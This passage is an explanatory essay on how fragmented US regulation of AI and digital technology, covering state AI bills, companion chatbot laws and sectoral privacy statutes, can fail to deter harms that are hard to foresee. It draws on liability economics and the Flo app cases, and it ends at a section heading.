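# Patchwork regulation of AI and digital technologies, and why it may fail to deter hard-to-foresee harms

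## What patchwork regulation is and how law deters harm

Patchwork regulation means governing one technology with many separate, uncoordinated rules. The rules overlap in some places, conflict in others and leave gaps. The term is used most often in the United States, which has no general federal statute on internet privacy or artificial intelligence, so the states write their own. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150.

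Companies usually object to a patchwork because complying with many rules is expensive. A different objection is that a patchwork may fail to deter some harms. Law deters harm when people avoid causing it because they expect legal consequences. A company that faces many partial rules may have little reason to prevent a hard-to-foresee harm, meaning one that lawmakers, and sometimes the company itself, had not identified when the rules were made.

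### Sectors, levels of government and countries

Lawmakers can regulate a technology sector by sector. A sectoral law covers one industry or one kind of data, such as hospital health records. A comprehensive law instead covers a subject across all industries within one jurisdiction (a country, state or city with power to make and enforce rules). Andrews noted in *Why targeted AI action could be the path for US regulation* that 19 American states had comprehensive privacy laws by 2025. Each of these laws applies only in its own state.

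Regulation can be divided by level of government, with a national legislature and the states or provinces below it all legislating on the same subject. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) summarises one strand of economic theory, under which each issue should go to the most local government that can manage it and that bears the full effects of its policy. Software fits this principle badly because a state's rule on a product sold nationwide has spillovers, which are costs or benefits for people outside the state, who have no vote there.

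Regulation is divided by country in the same way, except that no higher government can settle conflicts between laws. An app can have users in dozens of countries the day it is released, and each country's law applies to only part of what the company does.

### One app under several laws

Flo, a phone app for tracking periods and fertility, had more than 100 million users by early 2021. That January its developer, Flo Health, settled a case brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency. The FTC (2021) alleged that the company had shared users' health information with outside data-analytics firms after promising to keep it private.

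Finding the law that governs such an act takes some work. *Guiding Developers through Foundational Federal Laws Applicable to Mobile Health Technology*, from ONC, the federal office for health information technology, lists the laws that may apply to a single health app: the health-privacy law HIPAA, the statute on food, drugs and medical devices, a law on electronic health records, the FTC's own statute and its rule on health-data breaches, and a children's privacy law. Which of them apply depends on what the app does, who uses it and how they get it. State laws add to the list. HIPAA is the law most patients have heard of, but Straight Arrow News' *Federal jury finds Meta illegally farmed data from Flo period-tracker app* pointed out that it does not always cover apps outside the medical system.

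The FTC based its case on the broken promise. Its complaint also alleged that the same sharing breached a framework for European personal data, according to Digital Watch's *US FTC settle with women's fertility tracking app over health data disclosure*. The settlement required Flo to get an independent review of its privacy practices and to ask users before sharing their health information. It included no monetary damages, according to Law Commentary's *Fertility Tracking App Flo Settles with FTC after Alleged Deceptive Data Sharing*.

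Users also sued over data they had entered between November 2016 and February 2019. Flo, Google and the analytics firm Flurry settled for a total of $59.5 million, according to *Frasco v. Flo Health Inc*, a page by Labaton Keller Sucharow, one of the users' law firms. Meta, whose code inside the app had collected users' answers, went to trial and lost before a jury in August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Meta's Health Privacy Trial Loss Spotlights Power of Wiretapping* explained that the users won under a California wiretapping law from the 1960s, which carries a penalty of $5,000 per violation. The users' lawyer said there could be 1.6 million claimants, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (2025). At one violation each, the penalties would come to $8 billion, whereas the federal settlement over the same flow of data required no payment.

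Suppose a rival app sends out the same answers but promises nothing about privacy. Its users download it from an app store, not through a doctor, and live in a state with no privacy statute and a weaker wiretapping law. The FTC has no broken promise to cite, HIPAA may well not apply, and California's law doesn't apply. A good lawyer might still find an argument, but the practice falls into a coverage gap, meaning that no existing rule clearly covers it.

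### Who makes and enforces American law

Congress passes federal statutes, and each of the fifty state legislatures passes its own. Agencies such as the FTC write more detailed rules and bring cases, within the powers that statutes give them. Each state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, sues companies that break state law. Attorneys general do not have to wait for a new statute. Andrews reported that the attorneys general of Massachusetts and Texas expect enforcers to look for existing laws that cover AI.

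Private individuals can sue too. Some of their claims rest on common law, which judges have built up case by case and which includes the law of accidents. Others rest on a statute that grants a private right of action, which lets affected people sue without waiting for a government body. Most states' privacy laws grant no such right, which leaves enforcement to the attorneys general. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, argues in Tech Brew's *Will US AI regulation follow the same path as data privacy?* that those offices lack the resources for the job, and that big companies treat the small risk of a case as a cost of doing business. Fitzgerald is a campaigner and offers no measurements, but the claim about incentives is specific.

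When federal and state law conflict, federal law prevails because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes it "the supreme Law of the Land". This displacement of state law is called preemption. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) describes two ways it can happen. Congress can write it into a statute, or courts can infer it, either because federal regulation already fills the field, as in nuclear safety, or because the state rule conflicts with the federal one.

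How much state law survives depends on whether Congress sets a floor or a ceiling. A federal floor lets states add stricter rules. The Clean Water Act works like this, as ChangeLab Solutions explains: it displaces state pollution standards that are weaker than the federal standard and leaves tougher ones alone. A federal ceiling does not let states go further. When Vermont required labels on genetically modified food, Congress barred all such state requirements and put a far weaker national standard in their place, as Fu and Phillips-Robins recount. They find that Congress has rarely displaced state law without supplying a federal rule of its own. (Washington is now arguing over preemption of state AI laws, and the main federal attempts of the past year have all stopped short of a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State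 AI* (2026).)

Federal preemption can block common-law suits as well as state statutes. In 2000 the Supreme Court held that federal car-safety regulation displaced certain common-law claims, although the statute's preemption clause did not expressly cover them. Losing such suits matters especially for unforeseen harms. Opponents of broad preemption argue that agencies can never anticipate everything a business might do, and that common-law suits address harms that regulations miss.

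### Rules before harm, liability after it

Some rules, such as licences and compulsory testing, apply before anyone gets hurt. Liability applies afterwards, when a court orders whoever caused the harm to pay for it. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that liability also works in advance, because the prospect of paying gives a company a reason to be careful.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act placed duties on developers before anyone had used their systems. Under ordinary discrimination law, by contrast, Fu and Phillips-Robins explain that a court typically finds liability after discrimination has happened, and mostly against the employer or landlord who discriminated. It is harder to sue the firm that supplied the software. Colorado replaced the act in May 2026 with a lighter law based on notices, so the original was never fully tested.

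Rules that apply in advance suit harms that no payment can undo, such as a death or a corrupted election, but someone has to predict the harm to write the rule. Liability doesn't require that prediction, which is an advantage with a technology that has thousands of uses, but it applies only after the first victims have been hurt. Many never recover anything, because when a million people lose fifty dollars each, none of them has a reason to hire a lawyer. And where the law is incomplete, leaving open whether a given harmful act will be punished, the company cannot be sure it will have to pay anything.

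### When a precaution pays

In the economics of liability, a company compares the cost of taking care with the damages it expects to pay. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, models a person or firm that can spend an amount x on care. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. The best amount of care for society minimizes the total of care and expected harm, x + p(x)h. If the injurer must always pay for the full harm, its own expected costs are also x + p(x)h, so self-interest leads it to take that amount of care.

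For a single precaution the condition is simple. The expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the chance that the company will actually have to pay it. A company takes the precaution when the cost is below the fall in expected penalty that the precaution brings:

cost < q × (p₀ − p₁) × D

Here p₀ is the chance of harm without the precaution, p₁ is the chance with it, D is the penalty, and q is the chance of incurring the penalty if harm occurs.

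Suppose a precaution costs $4 million and cuts the chance of a $100 million harm from 10% to 2%. Expected harm drops from $10 million to $2 million, so the precaution saves society $8 million. If the company always pays a penalty equal to the harm, its own expected savings are also $8 million, and it takes the precaution. If it pays the penalty only 40% of the time that harm occurs, it saves $3.2 million, which is less than the precaution costs, so it runs the risk instead. The company gains from taking the precaution only if the chance of a penalty is more than 50%.

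An obvious remedy is a larger penalty. Shavell shows that if injurers pay only with probability q, damages of h/q restore the right incentive. In the example, damages would be $250 million, since 40% of that is $100 million. But a court has to estimate q, and the company must have $250 million to pay. In a coverage gap q is zero, so even a very large penalty deters no one. Size and certainty also may not trade off as smoothly as the formula implies. Curl and Rozenshtein cite a review of deterrence research which found that the certainty of punishment matters far more than its severity. That review concerns crime, and companies may weigh penalties more deliberately than criminals do, but it gives a reason to worry more about a low q than about a low D.

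Most accident law follows the negligence rule, under which an injurer pays only if its care fell short of a standard set by the court. This strengthens the incentive to take care, because a company that meets the standard owes nothing. In the example, skipping a required precaution would expose the company to the whole $10 million of expected liability instead of the $8 million difference. But the court has to know what the right precaution was. Under strict liability, where the injurer pays regardless of care, the court needs to see only the harm. This difference matters little for a familiar danger such as a speeding truck, but with a new technology the court may have no settled standard to apply.

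### Harms that lawmakers missed and harms that nobody foresaw

The formula assumes that the company knows its own risks. Often it does, even when lawmakers do not. A company that builds another firm's tracking code into a period app is well placed to find out what that code sends, whether or not any legislature has thought about period apps. For harms like this, the company can know p₀, p₁ and the cost of the precaution, but deterrence is weak because q is low. A broadly worded law can raise q without naming the practice, as the California wiretapping law did.

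Other harms surprise everyone. The law cannot make a company take a specific precaution against a danger it has never imagined, but it can influence how hard the company looks for dangers. Courts sometimes excuse freak accidents on the ground that nobody could have foreseen them. Shavell gives the example of a dog that drinks nitroglycerin left at a mining site and explodes. He objects that courts have trouble telling which accidents were foreseeable, and that the excuse weakens the incentive to learn about risks.

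To see how strong that effect can be, suppose the company in the earlier example doesn't know about the danger, but a $1 million study would reveal it. Under full liability, the danger costs the company $10 million in expected penalties if it stays unaware and $6 million if it finds out ($4 million for the precaution and $2 million for the remaining risk). The study is therefore worth paying for if the company thinks there is more than a one-in-four chance that the danger exists. If the law excuses unforeseen harm, staying unaware costs nothing and finding out still costs $6 million, so the company is better off not doing the study. The study is also useless if penalties are imposed only 40% of the time, because the company wouldn't pay for the precaution even if it knew about the danger.

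### Separating fragmentation from other causes

All of these failures can occur under a single law. If a country had one comprehensive statute and an agency with enough staff to catch only two in five offenders, the company would still save $3.2 million and make the same decision. Slow courts, capped damages and ignorance can weaken deterrence there too.

Fragmentation can even strengthen deterrence. Suppose two authorities can each punish the same act, and each independently succeeds 40% of the time. At least one then succeeds 64% of the time, so the company's saving rises to $5.1 million and it takes the precaution. Fragmentation weakens deterrence instead if the act falls between the two authorities' powers, each leaves the case to the other, or each can charge only for the victims inside its own borders.

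Weak deterrence may be due to fragmentation itself or to something else. One way to tell is to imagine the separate rules merged into one, with budgets and penalties unchanged, and ask whether the company would decide differently.

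## How fragmented rules arise

Patchworks tend to develop in the same order. A new practice spreads through an industry while no authority is responsible for monitoring it. A death, a leak or a lawsuit then makes one of its harms public. Several authorities respond at about the same time, each writing rules against the harm that made the news, and later lawmakers copy and amend those rules. The initial inaction needs the most explanation, because dozens of authorities could act.

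### The regulatory commons

The law professor William Buzbee offered an explanation in *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003). In a regulatory commons, many authorities could act on a problem, but none is responsible for it and each has reason to leave it alone. The name comes from the tragedy of the commons, in which herders ruin a shared pasture because each keeps the whole gain from an extra animal and bears only part of the damage. In Buzbee's version, the shared resource is the opportunity to regulate, and too few authorities use it.

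Fragmentation begins when a harm extends beyond any one authority's jurisdiction. A chatbot that encourages a teenager's self-harm raises questions of consumer protection, health, product safety and child welfare in every state where it has users. Each of those subjects has an authority that handles it, but the chatbot is a small part of that authority's work, and most of the victims live outside its jurisdiction.

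Because of the mismatch, people who want something done don't know whom to ask, so some write to the FTC, some to an attorney general and some to a member of Congress. No single office receives enough complaints to treat the matter as urgent.

Officials who act anyway spend staff time and political capital, and they may not get the credit, because voters can't tell who solved the problem and other authorities can claim a share. Those authorities may also act in ways that make the new rule ineffective, and the officials can't control them. Doing nothing is safer. Buzbee expects officials to get little blame for leaving things as they are, because when twenty offices could have prevented a harm, none stands out as the one that failed.

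The first authority to investigate a practice must also pay to find out how it works, how many people it hurts and which existing laws already cover it. The others can then read the results for free.

To illustrate how these incentives combine, suppose that solving a problem earns 10 units of political credit and that the research and drafting take effort equivalent to 3 units. A single responsible authority would then gain a net 7 units by acting. If five authorities share the field and each expects only a fifth of the credit, an authority that acts would expect 2 units of credit for 3 units of effort, so all five would wait.

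### From neglect to a burst of laws

The incentives that Buzbee uses to explain gaps in regulation can also produce duplicate rules later. Once a death is in the news, voters in each state ask what their own representatives are doing about it. Representatives then earn credit only by acting in their own state, and voters begin to blame them if they don't. If each of the five authorities can now earn the full 10 units from its own voters, each gains 7 by legislating, whether or not the other four have.

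The first law also makes the next one easier to write, since other legislatures can start from its text. If copying cuts the effort required from 3 units to 1, an authority will act even for the original 2 units of shared credit. Laws can therefore keep spreading after the news coverage has stopped.

Rules written at this stage are often strict, because a lawmaker who wants attention has reason to go further than the neighbouring state did. A strict rule demands a lot of the companies and acts it covers, but it is comprehensive only if it covers most of the ways a technology can do harm. A scandal draws attention to one vivid harm, and lawmakers earn credit by acting on it. A dozen strict laws may therefore make a penalty close to certain for that harm while leaving no chance of a penalty for the next kind of harm.

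Lawmakers can also claim credit without regulating anybody. Langehennig and Roney (2026) identified 3,124 state bills on AI and sorted them using a language model with human checks. About 62% would regulate. One in four was purely procedural, creating a task force, a study or a report. Some of those studies may be a sensible way to gather the information that regulating requires, but a legislator can sponsor one without knowing what the rule should be.

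### Committees, Congress and lobbyists

Congress divides its work among committees by subject. In the Senate, the Commerce Committee oversees the FTC, the Judiciary Committee deals with civil liability and criminal law, and a third committee handles health and education. A committee can write a rule for its own subject without much help, so sectoral laws are easier to produce than general ones. A general law on a technology that touches all three subjects needs several chairs to cooperate, and each chair wants to protect their own committee's jurisdiction.

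A federal bill also has to pass both chambers, usually with 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and disputes over whether to preempt state laws and allow private lawsuits have held up general privacy bills for years. A state where one party controls the government has fewer obstacles. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, a 2025 dissertation on more than 600 state AI bills, Kim found that bills were significantly more likely to pass when the sponsor was politically aligned with both the legislature and the governor. Democratic sponsors concentrated on oversight and risk, while Republican sponsors focused more on school curricula, safety and content. When Congress deadlocks, regulation is therefore left to the states, which address different parts of the subject.

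Companies ask legislatures for exemptions and sometimes supply the text of bills. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes a model bill, a template for legislatures to adapt, that the human-resources software company Workday reportedly developed and promoted. Large portions of it appeared in several state bills. Companies have a reason to offer such text, since a law they can accept may prevent a more burdensome one.

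When Kentucky was close to passing a privacy law, state senator Whitney Westerfield, who had sponsored a stronger bill, complained of "a lobby strong enough to water those protections down", according to *Framework debate shows as Kentucky nears comprehensive privacy law*, from IAPP, the association for privacy professionals. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports a similar pattern in state bills on the most advanced AI, where the strictest failed and more modest bills that mirror what companies already do became law. Successful lobbying could explain that pattern, but so could legislators' own caution.

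### How much the states copy each other

Copying among states is easiest to see in privacy law. *Models of State Privacy Legislation*, by the software industry group BSA, counts twenty states with comprehensive privacy laws and finds that all but California's share one basic structure. Their common text comes from Virginia's law, which IAPP traces to the original Washington Privacy Act, a bill that Washington's legislature repeatedly failed to pass.

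States alter the template as they borrow it. Iowa and Utah kept Virginia's structure but left out the right to correct one's data and the duty to assess risky uses of it, as IAPP's *U.S. states leverage existing models of privacy legislation* explains. The privacy-training firm TeachPrivacy criticizes the smaller changes, arguing that states made them to look unique and that they cause "headaches for corporate compliance" without improving protection much. Some later changes have been substantive, though. Future of Privacy Forum's *Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2025) describes each new law as building on earlier ones and lists nine states that amended theirs in 2025. When it was published, no new state had yet passed such a law that year.

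Legislators copy AI bills from other states much less often, at least in the years researchers have measured. Kim compared bill texts from 2017 to 2025 and found that most close matches were between bills from the same state, where legislators reintroduced a failed bill in a later session or filed duplicates in the same session. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a conference paper apparently drawing on the same data, concludes that copying between states is rare and mostly involves definitions.

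Pham and colleagues looked for copying from three model bills: one from Workday, one from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, and one from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts legislation for the states. They collected 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions, introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, and compared each bill with the models sentence by sentence. They counted a bill as highly similar if at least ten of a model's sentences each had a match of 80% or better in the bill.

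Twelve bills passed that test for the Lawyers' Committee model, nine for Workday's and four for ALEC's. Together, these are at most 25 bills, or about 1.4% of the sample. The number of bills resembling Workday's fell from five in 2024 to one in the first months of 2025, possibly because press coverage and opposition had made the template awkward to use.

These figures are a low estimate of copying in general, because the test covers only three templates and a short bill can borrow its most important clause without reaching ten sentences. A match also does not show who copied whom. Four of the bills that resemble the Lawyers' Committee model date from 2023, but the committee did not publish its model until December of that year.

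Introduced bills also differ from enacted laws, since most bills die and a legislator may file one to make a point. *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (Hansen, Jansa and Gray, 2018) compared the text of nearly 400 bills for 12 policies that spread between 1982 and 2014, using a similarity score common in plagiarism detection. It found that legislatures with fewer resources copied more text from earlier adopters. The most likely reason was too little money for staff, but the evidence for this was inconclusive. Missouri's governor once vetoed a bill whose sponsors had copied a citation to the wrong federal statute from an ALEC template.

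Agencies also borrow text. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) counts identical runs of up to ten words in states' AI advice to schools. One example of copying it shows involves a template from the organisation TeachAI and the guidance of West Virginia and Utah.

For hard-to-foresee harms, the finding about definitions matters more than the overall amount of copying, because definitions determine which products and acts a law covers. Two states can impose quite different duties and still share a coverage gap if they copied the definition from the same source.

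### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots hold ongoing, personal conversations with a user, often in the role of a friend or romantic partner. Character.AI, one of the best-known services, opened to the public in 2022. For about three years after that, no American state had a law in force written specifically for such products, although general consumer-protection and accident law applied to them.

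In February 2024 a 14-year-old user of Character.AI died. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October, alleging that the chatbot was deliberately designed to make him use it compulsively and that sexual and emotionally intense conversations had contributed to his death. According to AlgeriaTech News, other suits followed in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York, and Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case in January 2026. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who had died that April at 16, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Because ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant, their case raised the question of which chatbots a companion law should cover.

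The federal response was an inquiry in September 2025, when the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test and limit the effects of companion chatbots on children. Such an inquiry can give other authorities information they lack, but it does not itself require a company to change its product.

New York and California both passed laws on AI companions in 2025. New York's took effect that November and California's in January 2026. *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the laws address similar concerns but set different rules on notices, reports and disclosures. California lets injured people sue, whereas in New York only the attorney general can.

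Washington and Oregon followed California with companion chatbot laws in March 2026. The law firm Spencer Fane describes both as expressly modelled on California's law, with targeted changes. Washington's definition of a companion chatbot is similar to California's, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). The duties expanded more than the definition did. Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) notes that the two newer laws extend to product design and the techniques companies use to keep people talking. Washington restricts techniques such as having a bot imitate a romantic partner or ask a child for purchases to keep the relationship going, according to IAPP's *A view from DC as chatbots go mainstream new laws proliferate*.

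By 1 September 2026 twelve states had companion chatbot laws, which Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) compared in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. All twelve laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to help. The table gives the main differences Tobey, Carr and Atleson found, and the enforcement rules in New York and California.

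| State | Which chatbots it covers | Extra duties for minors | Distinctive features |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York (2025 law) | Human-like bots that sustain a relationship | No | Only the attorney general enforces it |
| California (2025 law) | Human-like bots that sustain a relationship | Yes | Injured people can sue |
| Washington | Human-like bots that sustain a relationship | Yes | No bot may claim to any user that it is human |
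| Oregon | Human-like bots that sustain a relationship | Yes | Clinical best practice must guide help for users who stay in crisis |
| Hawaii | Human-like bots that sustain a relationship, with no exception for business bots | Yes | Evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts |
| Georgia | Human-like bots that sustain a relationship | Yes | Age estimation, but only in proportion to the risk of sexual content |
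| Rhode Island | Human-like bots that sustain a relationship | No | A separate state law covers mental-health bots |
| Colorado | Any bot that simulates human conversation | Yes | Age estimation; limits on posing as a lawyer, dietitian or health professional |
| Connecticut | Any bot that simulates human conversation | Yes | Ban on offering minors a bot that is foreseeably capable of listed harms |
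| Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | Any bot that simulates human conversation | Yes | Broad definition combined with the more usual duties |

Companies can handle some of these differences more easily than others. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), from a firm that tracks state legislation, lists several schedules for reminding users that the bot is not a person. Some states require a reminder every three hours for minors, and others require one every hour. A developer can satisfy both by using the shorter interval everywhere. Estimating users' ages in Colorado takes more work, because most of the other laws impose duties toward minors only when the company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor.

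The duties these laws share closely follow the lawsuits. A company that has no procedure for detecting suicidal thinking already violates a specific statute in New York, California and Hawaii, and the other nine states' laws take effect in 2027. The laws give much less protection to an adult who slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot or loses savings on its advice. Several states go somewhat beyond the original cases, with crisis procedures that also cover eating disorders, violence towards others or severe emotional distress. But eleven of the twelve states exempt chatbots that serve business purposes or other narrow functions, and seven cover only bots that keep up something like a relationship. A customer-service bot that manipulates people could therefore fall outside most of these laws.

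Connecticut came closest to a rule for harms that have not happened yet. Most states require reasonable measures against particular outputs, while Connecticut's standard is whether it is reasonably foreseeable that a bot could engage in a harmful interaction. A company can therefore break the law before anyone gets hurt, which gives it a reason to test its product. However, the statute covers only the interactions it lists. The list is longer than other states' lists, but a new kind of harm would be covered only if it fit one of the entries.

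The first two states to legislate soon did so again. In September 2026 California passed new child-safety laws that include limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). In October, less than a year after its first law took effect, New York added the protections for minors that the law had lacked. *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse) describes bans on twelve categories of unsafe features, including bots that pretend to be human or encourage self-harm, and a requirement to check users' ages by more than one method. Ten other states had already enacted special duties for minors, so New York's legislators had many examples to draw on.

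### Whether authorities compete for territory

Buzbee has to answer an old objection based on the assumption, common among economists who study politics, that officials want bigger budgets and wider powers. If that assumption is right, agencies should be eager to claim a problem that no agency is responsible for, and the result should be too much regulation from the start.

Buzbee argues that officials want new authority only when they can control it and take credit for the results. A regulator with sole charge of banks can do both, so it may well try to expand. In a regulatory commons, the first regulator to act can't keep others out, and their choices may undermine its results. It also risks blame for a problem that nobody had blamed it for. Buzbee adds that people tend to favour the status quo, which is especially hard to change when harms are spread thinly over many victims and many regulators.

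The chatbot laws fit both views, at different times. Before the lawsuits, the authorities left the subject alone, as Buzbee would expect. After the lawsuits, states behaved much as the objection predicts, and several went further than the laws they had started from. New York and California moved first, which also fits Buzbee's theory, because a big state contains more of the victims and so gets more of the benefit of its own law. Hansen and colleagues' work suggests a rival explanation, that well-staffed legislatures are better able to write something new.

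Regulators' early inaction on companion chatbots is weaker evidence for Buzbee's explanation than it looks. Each authority may have been waiting for another to act, or hardly anyone in government may have known that teenagers were forming attachments to the chatbots. In the second case, a single national regulator could have been just as late. The timing of the laws alone cannot show which explanation is right, but records that an agency had received complaints and passed them on, or had considered a case and left it to someone else, would help.

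## How United States internet privacy law was built piece by piece

Privacy law has a much longer record than chatbot law, and federal officials received a proposal for general rules early on. In 1972 Elliot Richardson, the secretary of health, education and welfare, appointed an advisory committee to study how computerized records would affect the people they described. Its 1973 report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, proposed five principles, now known as fair information practices. No organisation should keep a secret system of personal records. People should be able to learn what information about them is on file and how the organisation uses it, to block uses beyond the original purpose, and to correct errors. Any organisation that keeps personal data should make sure the data are reliable enough for their intended use and take precautions against misuse.

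None of the five principles mentions an industry or a particular injury. The principle on new uses would have applied to a credit bureau in 1973 and to a period-tracking app in 2016. The committee wanted Congress to write the principles into a code for all automated systems of personal data, public and private, and to let individuals sue over violations. It did not want a central agency to supervise those systems, because it doubted that the country needed one or that the public would support one.

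In December 1974, four months after Watergate drove Richard Nixon from office, Congress passed the Privacy Act, which applied the principles only to federal agencies. Senator Sam Ervin's original bill had also covered private organisations. Congress instead set up a commission to study the private sector. The commission reported in 1977 that record-keepers differed too much for one statute, and recommended separate rules for credit, insurance, medical and other records.

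### Seven federal statutes

Congress had started legislating by sector before either report. In the 1960s, lenders, insurers and employers bought reports from credit bureaus, some of whose investigators also collected neighbours' gossip about drinking and marriages. People could lose a job or a loan over a file they had never seen. After congressional hearings publicised these practices, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gave people the right to learn what was in their files and to dispute it, and limited the purposes for which a bureau could sell a report. The act did not cover most of what companies recorded about their own customers, or most marketing lists.

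No comparable scandal prompted the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. The existing wiretapping law, passed in 1968, protected conversations that an eavesdropper could hear. Congress's technology office reported in 1985 that legal protection for email was weak or absent, and the young industry wanted customers to trust its services. The new act prohibited outsiders from intercepting electronic messages and restricted access to stored ones, but it allowed interception if one party consented. In 2001 a federal judge dismissed a suit over tracking by the advertising firm DoubleClick because the websites using its service were parties to the communications and had consented. California's wiretapping law requires consent from all parties, which helps explain why Flo's users won under state law.

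The next two statutes each followed a single notorious event. In 1987, while the Senate was considering Robert Bork's nomination to the Supreme Court, the *Washington City Paper* published a list of 146 films his family had rented from a local video shop. The films were unremarkable, but members of Congress, who also rented videos, passed the Video Privacy Protection Act within about a year. It bars a video business from disclosing what an identifiable customer watched. An early version of the bill also protected library records, but Congress dropped that part after a dispute over law enforcement access. Congress also left out book and music purchases.

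In 1989 an obsessed fan murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer at her home in Los Angeles. He had hired a private investigator, who obtained her address from California's motor vehicle department. The Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994 restricted what motor vehicle departments could release. It did not cover the same address in a property register or a commercial database. It also let licensed investigators keep using the records for approved purposes. Stalking is not an approved purpose, but a clerk has to rely on the investigator's word about why they want the records.

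Health privacy rules were a by-product of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), whose main aim was to help people keep their insurance when they changed jobs. The act also pushed hospitals and insurers towards standard electronic billing, which made records easier to share. Congress gave itself until August 1999 to pass a medical privacy law and missed the deadline, so the health department wrote the rules instead, as the act required. They apply to insurers, most doctors and hospitals, billing intermediaries, and the contractors of all these, but not to others who hold health information.

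The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 followed complaints by advocacy groups and a Federal Trade Commission survey that year. The survey found that 89% of children's websites collected personal information, while fewer than one in ten gave parents any control over it. The act requires a parent's consent before a site collects data from a child under 13, but it doesn't protect teenagers. It applies to a general-audience site only if the operator actually knows that a user is under 13, which gives companies a reason not to find out users' ages. Excusing unforeseen harm creates the same incentive in accident law.

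The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 let banks, insurers and securities firms merge, which meant a merged company could combine everything its parts knew about a customer. While the bill was before Congress, Minnesota's attorney general sued US Bank for passing customers' account information to a telemarketer. Congress added a privacy section that requires financial companies to send customers notices and let them refuse some sharing with outside firms. It did not let customers refuse sharing within the merged group.

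The statutes regulate information according to who holds it. When a woman is pregnant, HIPAA covers her hospital's record of the pregnancy, and Gramm-Leach-Bliley covers her bank's record of her payment to the hospital. If she buys prenatal vitamins at a supermarket, the shop can infer the pregnancy from her purchases, but no federal privacy statute specifically covers that inference, even though the shop's data may reveal as much as the hospital's.

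Several older federal privacy statutes let individuals sue, including those on credit reports, drivers' records and videos, the last with damages of $2,500 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *America needs a strong privacy law. The SECURE Data Act isn't it*). The 1986 communications law also gives individuals the right to sue. None of the three statutes that Congress passed between 1996 and 1999 gave individuals this right, so by the time the commercial internet arrived, Congress was relying much more on agencies to enforce its privacy rules.

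### What the Federal Trade Commission could do without a statute

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency with the broadest reach, had no general privacy statute to enforce. Its founding law has prohibited "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce since 1938. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. To prove that a practice is unfair, the FTC must show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

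At first the FTC hoped that companies would regulate themselves. In 1998 it found that only 14% of the commercial websites it sampled gave any notice of what they did with personal information. By 2000, 88% of busy sites gave some notice, but only 20% at least partly met all four of the agency's standards: notice, choice, access to one's own data, and security. In May 2000 a divided commission asked Congress for a general online privacy law and the power to write detailed rules under it.

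Congress didn't pass the general internet privacy law that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had requested. The Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill in 2002, but the full Senate never voted on it. By then the FTC had withdrawn its request. Timothy Muris, whom George W. Bush had appointed as chairman in 2001, thought it was too early for a general law and promised more enforcement of existing laws instead. The September 11 attacks had also shifted Washington's attention towards giving the government more access to data.

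The FTC's request doesn't fit well with a simple version of Buzbee's theory, but the agency would have been the main enforcer of the law it proposed, and so could have controlled the results.

The agency kept bringing cases one at a time. Its first internet privacy case, in 1998, was against GeoCities, a service that hosted personal web pages and had allegedly misled members about who would receive their registration details. In 2005 the FTC went further in a case against BJ's Wholesale Club, a retailer whose weak security had exposed customers' card data. BJ's had made no promise about security, so the agency alleged that the weak security was itself unfair. Thieves had used the data for fraudulent purchases, which provided the substantial injury that the unfairness test requires. The test is harder to meet when a disclosure is embarrassing but costs nobody any money, which partly explains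 why the agency has relied so heavily on broken promises.

Most companies that faced FTC privacy complaints settled. *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (Solove and Hartzog, 2014) compares these settlements to judge-made law because privacy lawyers study them to learn what the agency will tolerate. The comparison fairly describes how lawyers use the settlements, which also let the FTC respond to practices no legislature had specifically addressed. But a settlement binds only the company that signs it, and judges rarely reviewed the agency's reasoning.

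The penalties were weak too. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of its ban on unfair and deceptive practices. It obtains an order and can seek fines if the company violates it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 over alleged violations of a 2012 order. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away the legal route the FTC had used most often to recover money for consumers. A company with no order against it could therefore expect little or no penalty for a practice that nobody had yet challenged. In the deterrence formula, the standard's flexibility raised the chance of a case, but the penalty D was often close to zero for a first violation.

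### California and Illinois act first

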